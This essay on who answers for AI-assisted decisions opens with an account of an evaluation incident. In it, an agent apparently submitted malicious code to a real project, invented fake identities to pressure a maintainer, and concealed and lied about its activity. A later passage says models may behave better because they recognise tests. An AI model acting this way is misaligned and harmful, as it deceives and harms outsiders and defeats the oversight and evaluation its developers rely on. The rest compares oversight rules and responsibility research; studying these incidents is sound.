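In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and sent deceptive messages to other people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

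AISI's own decisions had made this possible. To find out what the models were capable of, its staff had given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools, and had turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by legitimate means. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The activity began on 25 July and continued until the 28th, when a general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

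### How AISI and Anthropic explained it

AISI itself published most of these failings on 4 August. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had also assumed that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend, didn't need explicit instructions about outsiders. But it didn't think its mistakes fully explained what had happened, because some agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions.

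In its first statement, Anthropic told Axios that the incident called for wider discussion of how to test increasingly capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Evaluation safety was mainly AISI's responsibility in this case, so the statement drew attention away from Anthropic's model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, noted that the model had been running without its cyber safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic has also acknowledged failures in security controls and the model's behaviour. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

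On 23 October both organisations published investigations of the model's conduct. AISI (2026) first insisted that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, then examined how alignment failures had contributed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report AISI's technical findings in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

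Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes Mythos 5's actions as going beyond the intended scope of the test and affecting real people. It also reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time, and that the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to generally released models.

Criticism of the model therefore accompanied an account of the human precautions rather than replacing it. AISI had also described its own failings in August, and had announced tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task was solvable, before it published its analysis of the model. That isn't agency laundering, which requires someone to obscure their own part. AISI's report does leave out whose job it was to review the decision on internet access, although the institute accepts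 as a body that it should have done so sooner.

Press coverage was less balanced. The model is the only actor in the headline of Arghire (2026), *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, so someone who read only the headline wouldn't learn that people had opened the internet connection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) instead wrote that it was AISI "who accidentally attacked other companies", which leaves out that one model behaved much worse than others in the same test. The choice of words probably affects blame, as the experiment on agentive language described earlier suggests.

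Suppose the malicious code had been accepted and had cost a Californian business money. Leaving aside the immunity that foreign governments usually have, section 1714.46 would cover both organisations, because Anthropic developed the model and AISI used it. Neither could argue that Mythos 5 had acted on its own. AISI could still blame Anthropic's training, Anthropic could still blame AISI's settings, and both could argue that the attack was unforeseeable. AISI has said it didn't anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity, but the next organisation to run such a test can't say that, because it can read AISI's report.

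### Can an AI agent do wrong?

Those who think an agent's choices matter morally can point out that the test conditions don't explain everything. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The numbers are small, and the runs weren't all set up identically, but the difference suggests that the model mattered as well as the open internet connection. Words like "deception" also describe the conduct more accurately than "misconfiguration" does. An organisation that saw only a configuration problem would repair the network and leave the model as it was. According to AISI, this matters in practice because people increasingly let models carry out long tasks without supervision, where nobody may have built a secure test environment around them.

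Ordinary moral reasoning also helps in judging the model's apparent excuse that it thought its targets were simulated. Thompson's limits on ignorance as an excuse would apply to a human in the same position. Someone who attacked a person after convincing themselves, on bad grounds, that the victim wasn't real would get little sympathy. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of alignment failures even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by saying the model thought it was a test.

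The opposing view is that such talk hides human decisions. Mythos 5 can't pay compensation or lose its job, and its tendencies came from training that Anthropic chose and carried out. Both organisations also call the agents' actions "unsanctioned", which suggests that the agents exceeded a limit, though nobody had told them what it was. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thinks that the only question in a lawsuit over AI is which humans or corporations should be responsible. Mondaq similarly cites a 1979 IBM training document, which taught that a computer can never be held accountable, and infers that those who deploy the computer may be held accountable instead.

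I think both views are partly right, because judging conduct to be wrong is different from holding someone answerable for it. "Mythos 5 deceived people" can be a true and useful criticism of the model even if the model can't answer for what it did. Concluding that the humans therefore have less to answer for would repeat the pie fallacy. What AISI should have done about its internet connection doesn't depend on the moral status of AI agents.

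If anything, an agent's capacity to choose increases the care people owe. The owner of a dog that bites must be more careful than the owner of a placid one, and cannot excuse a bite by saying that the dog acted on its own. Some legal systems hold owners of dangerous animals liable even when the owners are not at fault. The same reasoning would apply if an AI agent were more like a person than a dog, because an employer who knows that an employee lies to outsiders should supervise that employee more closely.

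Better behaviour could justify lighter supervision, but only if there is good evidence of it. eWeek reports that an Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with the later model Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Improved training would be some reason to expect fewer attacks in real use. But if the models recognised the tests, their results are little evidence of how they will behave with real people, and deployers have no reason to watch them less.

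## Rules that name a person who must answer, and whether they raise care

AISI accepted that it should have reviewed its agents' internet access sooner, but it didn't say whose job that had been. Some regulators and at least one large software project try to settle this in advance by requiring a named responsible person, who must answer for an AI-assisted decision. Someone who expects to explain a decision has a reason to check it first. But an organisation can also name someone just to have somebody to blame.

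Four rules of this kind work quite differently:

| Rule | Person named | What they must do | Their powers | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers regime | An executive | Take reasonable steps to control their part of the business | Can change the system, the staffing or the workload | A fine or a ban from the role |
| EU AI Act | An overseer chosen by the organisation that uses the system | Monitor the system and catch its errors | Can override an output or stop the system | Nothing under the Act, which fines organisations |
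| Australian government AI policy | An official for the agency, and an owner for each use case | Put the policy into practice, or answer for one use of AI | Depend on the agency | Public service discipline |
| Linux kernel rule | Whoever submits the code | Review all of it and take full responsibility | Can decline to submit it | Rejection and a bad reputation |

To compare these rules, suppose a woman applies for a loan, and her records lack one month because she changed banks. An AI tool treats missing numbers as zero, so it counts that month as one without income and recommends refusing her. A reviewer confirms the refusal after 20 seconds.

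### The bank executive

Britain created the Senior Managers regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for what their banks had done. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that describes the part of the business they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against the manager, but it must show that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regulators' conduct code separately requires managers to take "reasonable steps" to keep the business under effective control and within the rules, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

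At a British bank, the senior manager responsible under the regime would be an executive, perhaps the head of lending, rather than the reviewer who spent 20 seconds on the application. The FCA would ask what she had done about the tool before the refusal. She should be able to say whether anyone had tested it on incomplete applications, how many files reviewers handle in an hour and how often they overrule the tool. One mistaken refusal probably wouldn't lead to a case against her, but several hundred might. If she had ordered proper tests and the vendor then changed the software without telling the bank, she might have taken reasonable steps even though the applicant was refused the loan.

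It may be hard to tell which executive should answer for an AI tool. Addleshaw Goddard calls this one of the first questions about applying the regime to AI, because many people may be involved. For example, the head of lending may use a tool that the head of operations runs and the head of risk approved. If none of their statements of responsibilities covers AI, the problem of many hands returns among the executives the regime was supposed to single out.

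Executives also don't know exactly what "reasonable steps" means for AI. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* quotes FCA director David Geale telling MPs that individuals are "on the hook" for harm involving AI, but notes that no enforcement case had shown what a manager should do about a model that changes every week. In a report that Linklaters dates to 20 January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the committee wanted the guidance to cover how much assurance senior managers need when AI could cause harm.

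The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the examples as a way to help firms apply existing rules. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. In November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). That confirms who must answer, but Rundle's complaint is about what the regulator expects of them.

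An older case that didn't involve AI suggests how the regime might treat reliance on a vendor. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and the failures that followed locked many of them out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which runs the regime alongside the FCA, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he hadn't obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. By the same reasoning, a head of lending couldn't rely on the vendor's word that its tool handles missing data.

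### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The EU's rules address the reviewer much more directly. The AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, an overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also explicitly mentions automation bias as something overseers should stay aware of.

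Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

In the loan case, the provider should have enabled the reviewer to see that a month was missing. The bank should have taught her what a gap in the records might mean and given her the authority to reverse the refusal. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but a bank that allows 20 seconds per file would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

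The Act requires the bank to choose an overseer, but not to publish her name or give it to the applicant. If these articles are broken, the provider or the bank, not the overseer, pays the Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Her employer could still discipline her.

The applicant cannot yet rely on either article. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

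### Australia's officials and owners

The Australian government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* requires agencies to choose accountable officials, who are responsible for carrying it out. The first version, in 2024, largely did not specify who would answer for a particular system. Version 2.0, which took effect in December 2025 and phases in its requirements, adds an accountable owner for each use case within its scope. Agencies must also keep a register of these use cases and assess their impact.

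Suppose an Australian agency used the same tool to decide who gets a loan after a flood. The owner would have to explain why the agency thought the tool was suitable and whether its assessment had considered missing records. The accountable official would have to explain other failures, such as the agency not naming an owner for the tool or not assessing it. Neither would normally have seen the woman's application.

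Separating the two jobs would have helped during Robodebt, because an owner who had to describe income averaging in an assessment would have found it harder to leave out the lawyers' doubts. But the policy names public servants, and several of the people who could have stopped Robodebt were ministers. The policy might not have covered the scheme's fixed-rule software either.

The policy doesn't set fines or give the flood victim a right to sue. A public servant who breaks the code of conduct can face a reprimand, demotion or dismissal, but the Robodebt findings came years after the debts, when some of those responsible had already left.

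### The programmer who signs off

In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the person named is whoever did the work. Suppose an AI tool writes code that treats a missing temperature reading as zero, so the fan stops and the computer overheats.

Every change to the Linux kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding this line. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, take full responsibility for it and add their own sign-off. Maintainers who pass the code on also add their own sign-offs.

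By signing off, a contributor certifies only that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, as set out in the Developer Certificate of Origin. A programmer could truthfully certify this about code that makes computers overheat. The duty to review comes from the separate rule on AI. "Full responsibility" also doesn't mean liability, since the kernel's licence excludes warranties and most claims for damages. The contributor has to answer to other programmers, but the owner of an overheated computer probably can't recover any compensation.

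The rule's main advantage is that contributors may have to answer questions about their code before it does any harm, whereas nobody questions the bank's reviewer before she refuses the loan. The project's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. A maintainer can ask what happens when the sensor returns nothing, and can reject the change if the contributor doesn't know.

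This works only if the maintainers have time to ask. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that Lorenzo Stoakes, a leading reviewer, stepped back in November 2026 because of the volume of poor AI-generated submissions. A tool can produce a patch in minutes, and the person who submits it risks little more than a rejection, while a reviewer may need hours to find its faults. His experience shows that making people sign hasn't been enough to protect reviewers from unchecked work. It doesn't show how many contributors check their code, because he would notice even a few careless ones if they submitted a lot.

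Other AI systems now do some of the reviewing. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a bot called Sashiko and a budget for running several leading models on each patch. These systems might well catch the missing reading. But a contributor who leaves the checking to the bot has made the same mistake as a lawyer who assumes the vendor tested the research tool.

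### The disclosure tag that few people used

The kernel developers also tried making contributors disclose their use of AI. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rules to a maintainers' meeting in 2025, after which developer Sasha Levin agreed to write them down without promising to enforce them. In the kernel documentation released with Linux 7.0, the developers asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model, alongside the human sign-off.

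Few contributors used the tag. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of 18,533 recent changes had it, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, found that many people didn't know the rule. Another developer, Vlastimil Babka, argued that nobody could enforce the rule because people could deny using AI (quoted in Stoakes, 2026).

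In October Levin proposed dropping the tag, and the current documentation for AI assistants no longer includes an instruction to add it. Under the separate guidelines, contributors should still be open about substantial use of AI tools. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, supported the simpler test of whether developers understand their code. Dropping the tag didn't weaken their duty to understand it, because contributors owe the same care whether or not they admit to using AI. Maintainers lose a clue about which code to check more closely, but the tag was a poor clue if most AI-assisted code arrived without it.

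### When only one person is responsible

Naming one person seems to prevent diffusion of responsibility, but it has a drawback, which a formal result makes clearer. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) considers decisions that people or machines make in turn, each knowing what the others have already done. In the paper, an agent is responsible for an outcome if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome whatever the others did.

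To make this exact, they define win<sub>a</sub>(S) as the set of points in the process from which agent *a* can guarantee an outcome in the set S. They find these points by working backwards from the end:

- Every ending whose outcome is in S belongs to the set.
- A point where *a* moves belongs if at least one of the next points does.
- A point where someone else moves belongs if all of the next points do.

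Agent *a* is responsible for outcome Y if, at some point in the process, *a* could have guaranteed an outcome other than Y. Diffusion means that two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome.

Suppose a bank requires two officers, Ana and Ben, to approve a loan. Ana goes first, and the application reaches Ben only if she approves it:

| What happens | Who could have guaranteed the opposite? |
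|---|---|
| Ana and Ben both approve | Ana and Ben |
| Ana approves, Ben refuses | Ben |
| Ana refuses | Nobody |

If Ana and Ben approve a bad loan, both are responsible. If Ana wrongly refuses a good one, neither is, because neither could have guaranteed an approval that needed both to agree. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives another example of this gap. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board turns down an innocent prisoner, neither is responsible under this definition, because neither could have guaranteed clemency alone.

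Naumov and Tao prove that two agents can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them is a dictator, meaning an agent who can secure any possible outcome from the start, whatever the other does. In rough outline, suppose Ben makes the last choice and approves the loan. He is responsible because he could have refused it. If Ana could have ended the process earlier with a refusal, she is responsible too. To avoid this, Ana's moves must never rule out any outcome. She can affect only who makes the final choice, and whoever makes it must have every option open.

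Ana and Ben are then playing a game over who decides. In a finite game like this, with turns, full information and no draws, one player can always force a win. That player can therefore secure the final choice and pick any outcome.

A procedure with three or more agents may give none of them a sure way to make the final choice. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, an assembly sends a bill either to the king, whose decision is final, or to the governor, who can pass it on to the king or return it to the assembly for a final vote. Neither the assembly nor the king can guarantee making the decision, but whichever does will make it alone. Naumov and Tao call this an "elected dictatorship" and prove that every procedure without diffusion has this form.

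Responsibility can be diffused even when one party is a dictator, meaning that it can decide the outcome alone. In a simplified model of American lawmaking, Congress is a dictator because it can kill any bill and override any veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

### What the formal model omits

The result applies only when agents take turns. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. But with three or more voters, nobody can guarantee the result alone, so by the same definition nobody is responsible for it. Putting people in order doesn't always help either, as the clemency case shows. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking whether a procedure avoids diffusion is computationally hard in general, even if everyone acts just once in a fixed order.

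More importantly for AI, the model includes what each agent could have done but not whether they had any reason to do it. In the original loan case, the tool makes a recommendation and the reviewer always makes the final choice to accept or reject it, so under the model she alone is responsible. The result is the same whether she had 20 seconds or an hour, and whether or not she could see that a month was missing. A procedure can therefore avoid diffusing responsibility and still be a moral crumple zone.

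The model also doesn't account for degrees of responsibility or for how careful someone was. Under the model, Ana isn't responsible for wrongly refusing the loan, although she should have read the file. The model also treats an AI like any other agent, while Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

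The theorem is still useful because it shows the tradeoff in making one person solely responsible. If Ana and Ben can each veto a bad loan, they share responsibility for approving one. Making only one of them responsible would mean removing the other's veto, which is also a check on bad loans. The AI Act requires the extra check for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

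Diffusion in this formal sense differs from the tendency Darley and Latané studied. Two people can both be responsible without either putting in less effort. So a bank can keep both Ana and Ben, as long as it tells each what to check and doesn't let either rely on the other.

### Does having to answer make people check?

The best-known evidence that having to answer for one's work can raise care is an experiment from 2000. In *Accountability and automation bias*, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated monitoring aid that was sometimes wrong. Some of the students expected to have to justify their performance afterwards, either overall or specifically on the accuracy of their decisions, how well they tracked a target or how fast they responded.

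Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for accuracy showed less automation bias. They missed fewer problems that the aid failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Having to answer for tracking or speed didn't have this benefit. Naming a person on a form may therefore do little if their manager mainly asks how many files they got through. The bank's reviewer and naviHealth's coordinators are named on their work, but a target for speed or for agreement with the tool makes them answer for that instead of for accuracy.

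In *Automation bias* (1998), however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional airline pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful. The instruction may have had little effect because professionals already expect people to examine their mistakes.

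Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under particular conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. Their audience should be well informed, care about both accuracy and how they reached the decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People also shouldn't know what the audience wants to hear, because then they tend to say it.

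The Linux maintainers come fairly close to the kind of accountability that raises care, since they know the subject and ask for reasons before accepting anything. A regulator who arrives two years after a loan refusal fits less well, although an executive who expects the visit may prepare for it. A reviewer who knows that her manager likes the new tool is in the worst position, because agreeing with the tool is the easiest way to please her manager.

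Recent experiments have mostly tested the review itself. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors. Requiring reviewers to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. So a bank that makes a reviewer write a long explanation when she overrules the tool, but asks for nothing when she agrees with it, may get less checking than before. Asking for a short reason either way would be better.

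In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight by having about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so giving a person the final decision didn't filter out the discrimination.

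Neither of these experiments tested whether people check more when their name is on the result, so the direct evidence is still old and comes from simulators. It supports making people answer for accuracy but doesn't show that a name alone has much effect. A bank could cheaply test whether having to explain decisions makes its reviewers more careful. It could tell a random half of them that a colleague will ask them to explain ten of their decisions each month, then plant a few errors and compare how many each group catches.

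### A signature as a reminder

The kernel's experience somewhat supports the proposed certificate for lawyers who use AI, at least as a reminder. Many contributors missed the disclosure rule because they had never seen it, and a lawyer can't easily overlook a box that must be ticked before filing.

Research on signatures is a reason for caution, however. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest on a form if they signed it at the top instead of the bottom, supposedly because signing first made them think about honesty. In 2020 the same researchers and others failed to reproduce the effect, and in 2021 the journal retracted the original article over evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments. This undermines a popular reason for expecting a reminder to work, but it doesn't prove that signing is useless, because the studies only compared two places to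 sign.

A certificate could require information that is harder to supply without doing the work. A lawyer might have to attach the page of each case that contains the quotation, and the bank's reviewer might have to record which months of income she checked. Both could still lie, but neither could complete the certificate if they had simply forgotten to check.

### Ben Green's objection

The American scholar Ben Green thinks rules on human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some banned decisions made by software alone, some required that officials be free to overrule the software, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

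He first cites research showing that people are bad at the job these policies give them, because they defer to wrong advice, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart. He then argues that governments use the promise of oversight to justify adopting systems that would otherwise look too unreliable or controversial. The policy creates a false sense of security, and when the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

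At the level of policy, agencies use human review as an excuse to test a tool less thoroughly than they would have to if the tool decided cases by itself. Uber similarly relied on one operator to catch whatever its software missed.

Green would therefore put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

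One could reply to Green that imperfect overseers still catch some errors. In the pathology trial described earlier, the pathologist's final answer differed from the AI model's in 27 of the 120 diagnoses that the model got wrong. Even if all 27 answers were correct, the pathologists caught fewer than a quarter of the model's errors, but that still matters to 27 patients. Green could accept this and answer that an agency must count the errors the review lets in as well as those it stops. If the agency would have rejected a tool with 120 errors but adopts it because of the human review, the review has let in at least 93 errors and stopped at most 27.

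Other scholars would keep human oversight but improve it. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that institutions should plan for overseers' mistakes, for example by limiting how long people do the job and making them justify their decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) says an overseer needs enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

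Green argues that human reviewers are unreliable, and a government could quote that half of his argument to justify removing them and saving their salaries. Green doesn't recommend that. He wants agencies to reconsider the algorithm when they can't show that the oversight works. Robodebt shows the danger of removing the reviewers instead. The Australian government removed officers who had made imperfect checks, and the errors multiplied.

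Green's criticism applies most strongly to a rule that only requires a human to be present. It applies less to the Senior Managers regime, because the named person can decide not to buy the tool. Australia's impact assessments partly meet his proposal, but the agency assesses itself and doesn't need public approval. Under the AI Act, the bank and the provider keep their own duties when they appoint an overseer, so they couldn't satisfy a regulator just by naming her.

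### When a name does more than supply a scapegoat

To catch the mistake in the loan case, the reviewer would have needed time to open the bank statements and enough competence to know that a gap isn't the same as no income. The screen would have had to show her that a month was missing, not just a score. She would also have needed the authority to refuse the tool's recommendation without losing her bonus. If any one of these were missing, someone else in her place would probably have made the same mistake, and blaming her wouldn't improve the next decision.

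Those conditions still aren't enough. A reviewer who has them all can correct the decision for one applicant, but the tool will treat the next missing month as zero too. Only the bank or the vendor can fix the tool, and only the bank can give reviewers enough time. The organisation therefore needs its own duty, which it can't pass on to the reviewer.

| Condition | UK executive | EU overseer | Australian use-case owner | Linux contributor |
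|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Can make it for the role and for reviewers | Not mentioned, but perhaps part of "support" | Depends on the agency | Yes, though maintainers are short of it |
| Competence | The firm must check it, but not for AI in particular | Required | Depends on training | Must understand the code |
| Information | Can demand it from staff and vendors | The provider must supply it | Comes partly from the impact assessment | Can read all the code |
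| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes, over each output | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Duty on the organisation | Yes, with fines | Yes, with fines, but not yet in force | Yes, without fines | None on the contributor's employer |

As written, the AI Act comes closest to giving the reviewer what she needs, although a bank could comply with most of it and still set an impossible workload. The Senior Managers regime does little for her directly, but it names someone who can change the workload and who may personally lose money or a career for ignoring it. The kernel's contributor has the most control over their own work and the least excuse for not checking it. The Australian owner is well placed to ask questions before a system goes into use, but the policy doesn't require anyone to listen to the answers.

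A bank operating in both Britain and the EU will eventually have to follow both sets of rules, which fit together well. The reviewer answers for whether she read the application, and the head of lending answers for what the screen showed her, what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the tool, and whether she had enough time to read the application or only 20 seconds.
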